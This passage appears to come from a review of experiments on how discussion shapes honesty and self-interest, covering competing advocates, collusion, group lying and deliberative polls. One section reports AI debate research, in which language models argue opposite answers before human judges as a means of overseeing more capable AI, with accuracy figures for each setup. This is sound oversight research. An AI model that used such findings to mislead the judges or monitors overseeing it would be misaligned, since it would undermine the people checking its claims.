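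In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a game of this type with two senders whose preferences the receiver did not know. The senders consistently exaggerated but still revealed more information than theory predicts, as senders do in one-sender games. The exaggeration grew, and communication broke down. In an earlier experiment with competing senders, Minozzi and Woon (2013) found that people exaggerated more in the early rounds when the instructions used political language. Committee members who see a debate as political may therefore be less honest at first.

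*Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022) compared senders with and without competition and found that competition left people no better off. Competing senders lied a great deal, and receivers failed to detect the lies.

Similar problems arise when jurors cannot evaluate the evidence. *Expert Evidence*, a review of psychological research, describes experiments in which an expert witness relied on flawed research. Cross-examination did not make jurors better at noticing the flaws. When a second expert pointed them out, jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general but no better at telling good research from bad. However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that cross-examination and opposing experts sometimes help.

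Cross-examination may even do harm. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model a party who questions his opponent to persuade the court that the opponent is withholding evidence. They find that without appropriate safeguards this makes the court's decisions worse. A committee that invites advocates to accuse each other of hiding evidence should also ask the accuser to say what that evidence is.

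### Assigning a critic inside the team

Many teams have no outside judge or natural opponents, but they can still assign somebody to disagree. In devil's advocacy, one or more members criticise a proposal as strongly as they can. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup presents a plan, and another presents a counterplan based on opposite assumptions. In both cases, the team itself then decides.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the two methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in a 1986 experiment on business strategy. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out the soundest assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Schwenk pooled the experiments on these methods in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy produced better decisions than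 relying on an expert's recommendation, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

An assigned critic may be a poor substitute for a sincere one. In experiments that Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, group members who really held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than members who played devil's advocate. People evidently respond differently to an objection when they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

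Assigning a critic may also work less well when members are self-serving. The theory of competing advocates assumes an opponent who gains by finding what the other side has hidden. A colleague assigned the role of critic gains nothing by this and may have to work with the proposer for years afterwards. The experiments on assigned dissent mostly used problems on which all members wanted a good answer, so they show that criticism can improve a team's judgement, but not that it restrains self-serving members. A team that suspects a member of hiding something would probably do better to choose a critic who would lose from the proposal.

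### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Since 2018, researchers in artificial intelligence have studied debate because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving and colleagues proposed having two such systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. The first tests with human judges used questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not, like a board member who has not read the files that two department heads are arguing about.

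In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a story write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who read these arguments were no more accurate than judges who did not, and adding a round of replies did not help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe these exchanges as short debates without full access to the information.

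Michael and colleagues obtained a better result in 2023, when they compared debates between people with sessions in which a single adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the sessions with one adviser. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that skill at arguing helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

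In the two successful experiments, debaters could quote from the story, and software verified the quotations for the judge. A debater could still choose a misleading passage but could not invent one, and his opponent could quote the next sentence. This is close to the theorists' assumption that parties can conceal but not lie. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debates could also run for many rounds, and the judge could ask questions. These experiments differed from Parrish's in several ways at once, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most.

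### Contested claims and biased judges

More recent experiments use factual claims that judges already have opinions about, rather than stories. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. In 448 sessions, two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448, the judge spoke to one copy, which argued for an answer the experimenters had chosen at random.

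Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Judges with mainstream views gained most from having a debate instead of one adviser. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of single-adviser sessions, compared with 9 percent of debates. Judges with sceptical views improved under both procedures, and the difference between the two was not significant.

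The average for the single adviser conceals a large difference between advisers who argued for the truth and those who argued against it. Combining Rahman and colleagues' figures on this basis gives the following:

| Procedure | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, arguing for the correct answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

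Debate therefore protects the judge from a bad adviser but takes away part of the benefit of a good one. If judges responded the same way regardless of the advisers' records, a judge would do as well with an adviser who was on the right side 70 percent of the time as with a debate, and better with one who was right more often.

The choice of comparison therefore matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the experiments by Michael and Khan, debate outperformed advisers who argued for the correct answer only half the time. It reports two studies that gave human judges various kinds of help and found no overall gain over consulting a capable language model that chose which answer to argue for. According to the paper, there is no known published test in which human judges did better with any such procedure than with a modern model advising them freely.

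The tougher comparison is less relevant to a committee with self-serving members. A department head argues for his own budget whether or not he deserves it, so his position is poor evidence of the truth, much like that of an adviser assigned a side at random. If the committee can instead get an expert who has a good record and no stake in the decision, it may not need a debate.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. Each judge chose between two statements, read one debate between copies of a language model and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time so that neither had the last word. The researchers tried to have about half of the judges begin with the right general idea and half with the wrong one.

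| What judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with several judges' answers combined by weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are significant (*p* = 0.028 for each). The first is less impressive than it looks, because judges began well below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it. They finished 9 points ahead of judges with one adviser, but with about a hundred people per experiment, that difference could be due to chance. The gain on related questions, in the third row, is far from significant (*p* = 1.0), although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over. Weighted voting looks more promising and would be easy to adopt for a committee that already has several members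 to act as judges.

Judges who were unsure at the start gained more from the debate, and answers that judges gave with high confidence afterwards were more reliable. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a session with one adviser, although they were overconfident in both.

### Choosing the conditions for a debate

Length alone does not explain why some debates helped judges and others didn't. Carro and colleagues' debates contained at most 600 words and still improved accuracy. Longer exchanges between competing senders, by contrast, can give the senders more practice at exaggerating. Extra rounds are useful if they give an advocate time to answer a specific claim and the judge time to ask about it.

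The judge's ability to check what he hears seems to matter more. Accuracy after a debate was 58 percent in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where judges read only the arguments. It was 70 percent where the arguments cited sources, and 84 and 88 percent where quotations were confirmed. The questions differed in difficulty, so this ranking is only suggestive. The mathematics problems give better evidence because Boudreau and McCubbins assigned the conditions at random. Answers improved greatly when the experimenter did the checking, and also when listeners heard reasons they could check themselves.

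The judge should know enough to follow the advocates' arguments but less than they do, since otherwise he could decide without them. A board that must decide a technical dispute can add a member who understands the subject and has no stake in the outcome. The board should ask advocates for documents before asking for their opinions, give both sides access to the same files, and impose at least a small penalty on anyone it catches lying.

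None of this helps when both advocates want to hide the same fact. Before the debate, the board should therefore ask who would lose no matter which side won. If those people have no advocate, the board can appoint one, with access to the files too.

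## When discussion makes a group more self-serving

Two department heads who both keep quiet about collapsing demand are cooperating with each other at their funder's expense. Discussion can lead larger groups to do the same. Members who have learned to trust one another can stop free-riding, but they can also work together to overcharge a customer or deceive an employer.

A member serves the group by giving up money for the other members, and serves outsiders by giving up his own or the group's money for people who don't belong to it. A public goods game has no outsiders, so the two don't conflict there. In other settings they can, and an experimenter who measures only cooperation among members will then count a successful conspiracy against outsiders as a success for discussion.

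### Lying together

*I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2016) tested whether people lie more after talking to others who face the same temptation. Each of the 273 participants in Munich watched a video of a die roll and was asked to type in the number shown. Reporting a number from one to five paid €2 per point and reporting a six paid nothing, so a selfish person would always report a five. The computer had picked the video, so the experimenters could identify every lie, and the participants knew this.

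Everyone reported three rolls, the first and third alone. For the second roll, some people stayed alone, while others watched it in groups of three and could chat anonymously for up to five minutes before each privately entered a number. In half of these groups, each member earned whatever he reported. In the other half, members earned nothing unless all three reports matched. In a later control treatment, 39 people had five minutes to write down their thoughts alone.

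| Condition for the second roll | Lied about the second roll | Lied about the third roll, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Alone, after writing | 67% | 76.9% |
| Group chat, separate pay | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| Group chat, reports had to match | 89.7% | 82.1% |

On the first roll, only 31 to 41 percent of people in the main treatments had lied. But people who stayed alone also lied more the second time, so the effect of the chat is the 25 to 28 percentage point gap between them and the groups. The gap was about as large when group members were paid separately, so a wish to help the others earn money cannot explain it. By the third roll, the gap had shrunk and was no longer significant, because people who had never chatted were lying more by then.

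Thinking up excuses can't explain the gap either, because people who wrote alone produced arguments for lying at least as often as the groups did but lied much less. Kocher and colleagues conclude that such arguments have this effect only when people exchange them. Arguments for lying came up in 40 of the 78 chats and arguments for honesty in only 19. The chats also changed what members thought was normal. Before and after, participants guessed how many people in an earlier experiment had claimed the top payoff. The average guess rose by 31 to 36 points among those who had chatted, compared with 13 points among those who had stayed alone.

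Most members lied after the chat even in groups where nobody had lied on the first roll, so the shift did not depend on a few dishonest members corrupting the rest. In these groups, 79 percent lied when they had separate pay, and 92 percent did when their reports had to match. Without the people who had seen a five on the first roll, and so had no reason to lie then, the figures are 67 and 83 percent, based on just 13 groups. The journal version, *I Lie?* (2018), also attributes the shift mainly to communication.

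Partners can reach the same understanding without a chat. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), player A privately rolled a die and reported the result to player B, who then rolled and reported a result. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Honest pairs would report matches in 16.7 percent of rounds. The 20 German pairs who played for these stakes reported matches in 81.5 percent. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55 percent, so having a partner increased lying.

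The players evidently communicated through the reports themselves. Five of the A players claimed a six in all 20 rounds, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five B players reported a match every time. In one pair, after A had reported a string of fours, B answered a four with a six, apparently to suggest that they both report higher numbers.

A British experiment with 236 people produced similar results, and doubling the stakes made no difference. In a separate replication, *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) stress that context matters in studying collaborative dishonesty, so rates may differ between settings.

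An auditor who cannot see the dice can still check the pattern of reports. An honest pair has about a 1 in 3.7 quadrillion chance of reporting 20 matches in a row, yet half of the original pairs reported 20 in a row. In an office, the equivalent would be expense claims that always reach the limit, or two colleagues whose independent estimates never differ.

### Fixing prices

Sellers who compete on price also face a social dilemma. They earn more if they all charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the others. If they cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more.

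Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had 168 students at Exeter act as firms with no production costs. In every round each firm named a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all 300 simulated buyers. Firms that tied shared the sales. The same firms played at least 20 rounds together, and each further round then had a five in six chance of taking place. In the main treatments they first played without communication and then with a one-minute typed chat before every round.

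Suppose four firms all charge 100. Together they take in 30,000 points per round, or 7,500 each. A firm that cuts its price to 99 earns 29,700 that round, but nothing afterward if the others respond by charging zero from then on. The game has a five in six chance of continuing after each round, so it lasts six rounds on average, counting the current one. If all four firms stay at 100, each can expect to earn 45,000, so undercutting is a mistake. The table applies the same calculation to each market size and gives the average price at which firms actually sold.

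| Firms in the market | Value to each firm of sticking to 100 | Value of undercutting once | Selling price without chat | Selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90,000 | 29,700 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 45,000 | 29,700 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 30,000 | 29,700 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 22,500 | 29,700 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets when chat became possible. The increase was largest in markets with four firms, because two firms could already collude fairly well without chat. Four firms had an incentive to keep prices high without talking, but they failed to do so. Each would have had to trust the others to charge 100 and to punish anyone who didn't, and chat let them tell each other that they would. Eight firms should have failed even with chat, because undercutting was more profitable than keeping to the agreement. Their prices still averaged 55, but fell over time to about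 39 in the last five rounds.

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. Without talking, two firms again colluded more easily than larger groups did.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, examined what firms have to say to each other for collusion to work. Pairs set a low, medium or high price twice, and then changed partners. If both chose high both times, each earned 60 and then 120, or 180 in total. A player who secretly chose medium the first time earned 114 instead of 60. Whether this paid depended on what happened next:

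| Prices in the second period, after one player has cheated | The cheat's total |
|---|---|
| Both high (the partner forgives) | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Both medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Both low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

Only the harshest response brings the cheat below 180. Pairs who could not communicate soon stopped colluding. Letting them announce an intended price from a fixed menu increased collusion only briefly. A longer menu that included punishments also helped only briefly, because players threatened punishments that were too mild. When pairs could chat freely before setting the first price, collusion dipped and then recovered to a high level. Cooper and Kühn estimate that sending a sufficiently harsh threat reduced a player's own cheating by 40 percent and that receiving one reduced it by 26 percent. Promising to be trustworthy reduced the sender's cheating by 19 percent but did not reduce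 the partner's. Players chose what to write, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of person who makes threats.

Collusion was higher when players could chat again between the two periods than in any other treatment, although a second chat should have destroyed it. Once someone has cheated, both players are better off forgiving (120 each) than punishing (30 each). If they can talk, they should agree to forgive, which makes the original threat of punishment empty. Players did talk each other out of punishment, and cheats got off more lightly. But the players who had been cheated also used the second chat to reproach their partners, often at length, and this seems to have worked as a punishment that did little to reduce their own payoffs. However, *Credible communication and cooperation*, another experiment with a two-stage game, found that early agreements had less effect when players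 could talk again midway.

This is close to what happened in the public goods games and shared fisheries of earlier experiments, except that those had no customers. Members agreed on a plan and could respond when someone broke it. Cooper and Kühn say their account also covers teamwork and local public goods. The overlap isn't complete, because the Amsterdam students kept their promises in a game they played only once, when nobody could punish them afterwards.

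A price that stays at the maximum round after round is a warning sign of collusion. With four firms in Exeter, the selling price was exactly 100 in three quarters of the rounds with chat and in none without. Firms may still be colluding after they stop talking. When four firms had the chat first and then lost it, they still charged 67 on average, compared with 6 for firms that had never talked. Fonseca and Normann point out that a regulator will therefore underestimate the damage if it uses prices after a cartel's exposure as the competitive benchmark. Prices from before the firms started talking are a better guide. For investigators who can read the messages, *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion* offers a method that uses machine learning to identify patterns of conversation typical of cartels.

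### Bidding for a place in the majority

Some members of a group can use a conversation against other members. Suppose five people must divide €100. A computer picks one of them to propose a division, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the computer picks a new proposer at random and they start again. Before that draw, all five have the same prospects, so each can expect €20 and should accept any offer of at least that much.

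If three votes are enough, the proposer needs only two votes besides his own. He gives those two voters €20 each, keeps €60, and gives the other two nothing. If the vote has to be unanimous, he must give all four others €20 each, which leaves him with €20. Requiring unanimity therefore cuts the proposer's predicted share from 60 to 20 percent, even without any discussion.

When people play this kind of game under majority rule without communicating, they usually divide the money more evenly than the theory predicts. Agranov and Tergiman (2014) and Baranski and Kagel (2015) both found that chat moved groups closer to the prediction. According to Agranov, who reviews both experiments, the vast majority of successful proposals with chat paid only as many members as were needed to pass, and proposers kept a significantly larger share. Most messages were private. Members who feared being left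 out told the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer paid those who asked for the least.

In 2019 Agranov and Tergiman reported that chat had the opposite effect when votes had to be unanimous, making the divisions more equal. Members wrote mostly in public and mostly about fairness. Nobody could win by underbidding the others, because the proposer needed every vote.

Total earnings don't show this, because the group divides the same €100 whoever gets it. Chat even reduced delays under majority rule, so judging a discussion by how quickly it reached agreement would also miss the problem. It is more useful to check how many members end up with nothing, and whether members were negotiating privately with the proposer before the vote.

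If only one member can speak, he can exploit the others without allies. Feldhaus and Stauf studied groups of three in which somebody had to do a costly task for everyone's benefit. One member could announce whether he would volunteer. Most speakers said they would not, and one of the others usually volunteered instead. Communication made the group more efficient, but as Agranov notes, the speaker took the entire gain.

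### Talking within rival groups

Wildschut and co-authors found in a meta-analysis of experiments that groups also compete harder against each other than individuals do. But groups differ from individuals in several ways, including how many people share the blame and whether anyone has an ally to confer with. To isolate the effect of discussion, an experimenter has to compare rival groups that can talk internally with rival groups that can't.

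Voting experiments come close to this. Suppose two teams of six compete in an election, voting costs each person €1, and each member of the winning team earns €4. A coin toss settles ties. If nobody votes, everyone can expect €2. If everybody votes, the result is still a tie, but everyone can expect only €1 after paying to vote. Each team would like its own members to turn out, but when both teams turn out in full, everyone is worse off than if nobody had voted.

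Schram and Sonnemans ran an experiment of this type in 1996 with two teams of equal size. After 20 rounds in silence, the members of each team talked face to face for five minutes. Turnout rose, especially when the winning team took the whole prize. Each team had overcome free-riding, as groups do when they talk in a public goods game, but here much of the two teams' extra effort cancelled out.

In Eisenkopf's contests in Konstanz, by contrast, opponents could chat with each other and spent far less on fighting. So it matters whether rivals talk to each other or only among themselves. If both sides put in more effort after meeting separately, but their chances of winning stay about the same, the meetings are probably intensifying the contest.

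### Groups that talked themselves into generosity

These results suggest that discussion benefits the people who take part in it, but the group dictator experiments seem to be an exception. In Karlsruhe and in the German schools, people were more generous to refugees after chatting, although no refugees took part in the conversations.

Munich groups made up entirely of people who had reported honestly went on to lie, and Karlsruhe groups made up entirely of selfish people became less selfish. Both results contradict the idea that discussion strengthens whatever most members already want, as it does when like-minded groups polarise.

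Who loses the money may matter more. Participants in Munich lied to take money from an experimenter's budget, whereas the money in Karlsruhe came out of a refugee organisation's share. A group member can more easily tell two strangers that nobody will miss the experimenter's money. However, pairs in Cologne took about as much as individuals did, both from a children's cancer charity and from an association with no stated purpose. If the victim's identity determined whether discussion made people more or less self-serving, discussion should have widened the gap between the amounts taken from the two.

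Another difference is whether members need each other to profit. A firm in Exeter could not earn much by raising its price alone, so firms had a great deal to gain from an agreement. In Karlsruhe, a member could vote to keep the money without any plan or promise from the others, so talking added only the awkwardness of arguing for greed in front of them. On this view, talk is most dangerous to outsiders where members can gain only by acting together. Where members can profit separately, the outcome depends on which arguments come up and what members learn about one another's standards. Members of the Munich groups with separate pay could profit this way, and their arguments mostly favoured lying.

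This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would have to vary the victim and the need for joint action separately, with the same kind of chat in each condition. Until then, the safer version of the rule is that a discussion may benefit outsiders who take no part in it, but they can't count on that.

### Remedies that experimenters have tried

The evidence is clearest for changing what members earn. When Weisel and Shalvi paid player B a fixed €1 per round, reported matches fell from 81.5 to 41.5 percent. Honest pairs would have matched only 16.7 percent of the time, so many B players still lied to enrich their partners. The experimenters' costs fell from €8.56 to €2.80 per round, including the fixed euro. Fixing player A's pay instead worked about as well, even though B made the final report. In Britain, adding £2 to every payment, even for a failed match,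 also seemed to reduce lying, but the effect was only marginally significant.

Blocking side payments can also help limit collusion. In auctions that Agranov and Yariv ran in 2018, letting bidders chat had only a limited effect on prices. When bidders could also pay each other afterwards, the object sold for nothing in more than 70 percent of auctions. Bidders want something in return for letting someone else win, and that is hard to arrange without side payments.

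A unanimity rule protects group members from each other, but it protects outsiders poorly because they have no veto. The Munich groups whose reports had to match were in effect under such a rule, since any member could have ruined a lie by reporting honestly. All 39 groups agreed on a number, and in 35 of them the number was a lie.

Observation alone also did little to reduce lying. The Munich participants knew that the experimenters could see their lies, but nothing happened to those who were caught. Kocher and colleagues cite other experiments in which observed and unobserved people lied at similar rates. They suggest combining discussion with a strong code of conduct, or with monitoring and punishment, but did not test either. Groups that raised arguments for honesty in their chats lied less, which gives some reason to have a member state the case for honesty first, though these groups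 may have been more honest to begin with. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2020) observe in *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* that many experiments have compared penalties for cartels, but that little is known about how the penalties work.

A regulator can also restrict what people may say. Cooper and Kühn's fixed menus of messages failed to sustain collusion. Agranov describes an experiment in which price announcements raised prices only between two sellers with equal costs, while free chat also raised them in larger and less equal groups. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found in *Communication and Market Sharing* that prices rose only slightly when firms exchanged hard information, meaning facts a listener can verify, but substantially when they exchanged soft information. Such restrictions suit competitors, who have few good reasons to plan together, but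 in a committee they would also remove much of the benefit of talking.

Including more insiders in a conversation can harm outsiders. Möllers, Normann and Snyder studied a supplier that sold through two other firms. When the supplier could chat privately with each firm, output fell halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When all three chatted openly, it fell all the way to the monopoly level. Banning private caucuses, which helps a divided committee, would therefore have hurt these firms' customers.

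Outsiders might do better if they could join the discussion. The Exeter markets did not test this, because the buyers were simulated and could not object. Bargaining experiments provide partial evidence. Dictators give more when recipients can write to them, and in the ultimatum game, where recipients can also refuse the offer, free face-to-face conversation leads to more equal splits. But Rankin found in 2003 that recipients in an ultimatum game earned less when they could request an amount before the offer. A customer or neighbour who can only submit a demand may therefore gain less than one who can join the discussion and respond to its members.

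## Checking whether conduct changes in real forums and communities

Laboratory participants mostly play for small sums with strangers and leave when the session ends. Members of a village or a city live with the results of their decisions, remember old quarrels and know who has power over them. Talk may have less effect under these conditions, or it may have more because people expect to meet again. Field studies can test this, but many, like many laboratory studies, record only questionnaire answers.

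### Saying one would pay

Clean electricity raises the same problem as the public goods game. A customer who pays extra for wind power bears the whole cost but gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in and around Texas held deliberative polls on how to meet future demand. The sampled customers first answered a survey by telephone. Some then came to a weekend of discussions with one another and with experts, and answered the survey again at the end.

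In *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?*, Wang, Fishkin and Luskin (2020) used data from seven service areas to test Tocqueville and Mill's idea that deliberation makes citizens more willing to support policies that help the community but leave them somewhat worse off. By the end of the weekend, participants said they would pay more for renewable energy, conservation and meeting everyone's basic needs. The researchers interpret this as a rise in public spirit.

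Many more participants became willing to pay extra, but the amounts were modest. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, report that the share willing to pay anything extra for purposes such as more wind or solar power rose from 52 to 84 percent across the eight polls. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, report that the polls' median offers for renewable energy ranged from $1 to $5 a month before the weekend and from $1.50 to $6.50 after it.

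Customers may simply have learned what things cost. Lehr and colleagues found that people who first offered a lot tended to lower their offers, while people who first offered little or nothing tended to raise them. Someone who learns that two dollars a month would pay for a useful amount of wind power may offer that much without caring any more about his neighbours.

The polls also had no comparison group. Luskin and colleagues argue that this matters little because there was no major news about electricity at the time. They add that a few charismatic speakers can't explain the changes, because the eight polls gave similar results although 141 of the 231 experts appeared at only one of them. But similar results don't rule out an influence that all eight polls shared. Every participant had just spent a day or more discussing the public interest as the guest of an electricity company, and may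 have felt that a good citizen ought to offer something.

Fewer than a quarter of the people interviewed attended. Many of those selected were never interviewed, so attendees made up just under 10 percent of the original sample. Attendees' interview answers about what they would pay were fairly typical, differing significantly from those of non-attendees on only 7 percent of questions. But their answers about joining the company's optional programmes differed on 81 percent of questions.

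These customers did not have to pay the amounts they named. Lehr and colleagues warn that people spend less than they say they will in surveys, and use the dollar figures only to show which options customers valued more.

Four of the polls asked who should pay the extra cost of renewable energy, and many participants wanted to spread it over all customers rather than leave it to volunteers. In the discussions, they pointed out that a small charge on everyone would buy far more than a few volunteers could. This is a sensible answer to free-riding, but it doesn't require much generosity. A customer who would never pay two dollars alone may vote for a two-dollar charge on everybody because everyone else would then pay too.

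A stronger test would end the weekend by offering participants a binding contract at a higher price, and make the same offer to randomly chosen customers who had not been invited. A poll on two topics can also provide its own comparison group. If half of the participants start with one topic and half with the other, a questionnaire at the midpoint lets researchers compare people who have discussed a topic with people at the same event who have not reached it yet. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, ran a randomised experiment inside a deliberative poll on airport expansion and revenue-sharing among New Haven and its surrounding towns.

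### Members, volunteers and the public

People who give up their weekends to discuss a public problem probably cared about it already. In 2024 a citizens' assembly in Austria gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure how much that prior interest matters. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who objected to the lack of taxes on fortunes like hers, provided €25 million and let 50 residents decide who should get it. They met in Salzburg for six weekends, heard experts on wealth and taxation, and worked with professional facilitators.

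The organisers invited 10,000 randomly selected residents. From those who volunteered, an algorithm drew members at random in a way that made the council resemble the population while keeping the volunteers' chances as equal as possible. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, surveyed the members, volunteers who had not been drawn, and a separate sample of the public. This allowed them to split the gap between members and the public into two parts:

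members − public = (members − other volunteers) + (other volunteers − public)

The first part is the effect of taking part and the second is the effect of self-selection. The table gives their estimates on scales from 0 to 1, after adjustment for differences in background. (The parts don't add up exactly because the adjustment differs from one comparison to the next.)

| Outcome | Taking part (standard error) | Self-selection | Members compared with the public |
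|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the share of wealth held by the richest 1% | 0.306 (0.072) | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| Wants wealth distributed more equally | 0.034 (0.019) | 0.101 | 0.202 |
| Supports wealth and inheritance taxes | 0.0002 (0.036) | 0.106 | 0.138 |
| Prefers the tax design most popular in own group | 0.407 (0.063) | 0.106 | 0.538 |
| Takes part in politics in other ways | −0.105 (0.049) | 0.107 | 0.026 |

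When the members are compared with other volunteers, there is no sign that the council made them keener on taxing wealth. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.07. Comparing the members only with the public would have suggested that the council did increase their support.

That interval is narrow, but we can learn little from the result about whether deliberation can win over people who oppose such taxes. The volunteers who were not drawn already averaged 0.93 out of 1, so the council could have raised average support by at most 0.07.

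The last row of the table shows that members reported less political activity than the other volunteers. Disslbacher and colleagues had also surveyed both groups shortly before the first meeting, and members were already less active then. The gap did not change over time, so it is not evidence that the council made members less politically active.

The council did change what members knew and how much they agreed. Afterwards, 87 percent of members favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million, and 77 percent favoured the same exemption for inheritances. They may have found the arguments for that figure convincing, but it had also appeared on the council's website and come up repeatedly in discussion. Disslbacher and colleagues say their design can't separate the effects of information, discussion and the setting.

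The council gave away €25 million, mostly to existing civil society projects. On the first weekend, the members agreed that none of the money could go to themselves or to people close to them, so their later decisions were unlike those in a dictator game, where players can keep the money. Each member also received €1,200 per weekend for attending. No comparison group faced the same choice, so we don't know whether a group without six weekends of discussion ahead of it would have adopted the same rule.

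Eight months later, members still knew more about the distribution of wealth than the other volunteers and still held more similar views on how to tax it. By then, only 28 members, or 56 percent, answered the survey. The comparison group was also incomplete, because only 305 of the 1,374 volunteers who were not drawn had agreed to join the study. If the most committed of them were the most likely to agree, the comparison would understate the council's effect on its members.

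### Discussion compared with private reflection

Even a good comparison group does not by itself show whether people needed to talk. The essay-writers in Lyon and the note-writers in the German schools served to test this. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues took the same approach to a live political question in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*.

They recruited constituents of two United States senators to consider immigration reform, and told them that the senators would receive a report on the results. The 402 people in the analysis had access to the same information under three conditions:

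- *Discussion* (198 people): participants joined a moderated online chat of 45 minutes to an hour, in groups of two to nine.
- *Reflection* (102 people): participants worked through the same steps alone, in a questionnaire designed to stop them from rushing.
- *Information only* (102 people): participants could read and watch the material or skip it.

Across 41 survey questions scored from 0 to 1, reflection raised the average answer by 3.3 percentage points over information only, and discussion raised it by 5.8. The difference between the two is significant (*p* = 0.006). Discussion therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of private reflection, as it did in the experiments with money.

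It mostly added a better opinion of the experience. The table shows the gain over information for only four of the nine types of outcome.

| Outcome | Reflection | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | +4 | +10 |
| Belief that one has learned something or changed one's mind | +5 | +9 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | +3 | +9 |
| Correct answers in a factual quiz | +7 | +4 |

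People who had talked felt they had learned more than people who had reflected alone, but they did no better on the quiz. Although the difference in quiz scores could be due to chance, the quiz was the only outcome that didn't rely on self-report, and the only one of these four on which discussion had no advantage.

The experiment also shows how randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable. The discussants had to turn up at a fixed time, whereas people in the other two conditions could fill in their questionnaires at any time within a set period. Another 32 people joined a discussion but never completed the survey. Minozzi and colleagues found that the discussants differed from the others in some respects, and weighted the answers to make the groups match. Weighting can correct for traits the researchers measured, such as age, education or interest in politics, but not for reliability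 or good nature, which they didn't measure and which would matter a great deal in a study of selfishness.

The best-known test of how long such effects last is America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. The weekend brought Republicans and Democrats significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back, and the difference from the comparison group had largely disappeared.

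A year after the event, however, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by only 4 points in the comparison group. The organisers think the weekend made people more attentive to politics and more confident in their own opinions, and that these effects grew during the campaign. If so, a survey of policy opinions at ten months would have missed the lasting effect. But America in One Room provides no evidence on whether participants became less selfish, because people can hold any opinion or vote for any candidate without giving up money or a chance to take some.

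### What villages did afterwards

Studies of aid programmes come closer to measuring conduct. In community-driven development, donors give a village a grant and require its residents to decide together how to use it, often requiring that women and other excluded groups take part. Donors hope villagers will learn to cooperate and keep doing so after the money is gone.

*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2011) evaluated a community-driven development programme in Sierra Leone after the country's civil war. The programme combined grants, intensive training and requirements to include marginalised groups. Communities were randomly assigned to take part, and the study covered 2,832 households in 236 villages, according to IPA's *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone*. Participating villages gained better public goods and did better economically in the short run. But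 the programme had no sustained effect on collective action, village decision-making or the involvement of marginalised groups.

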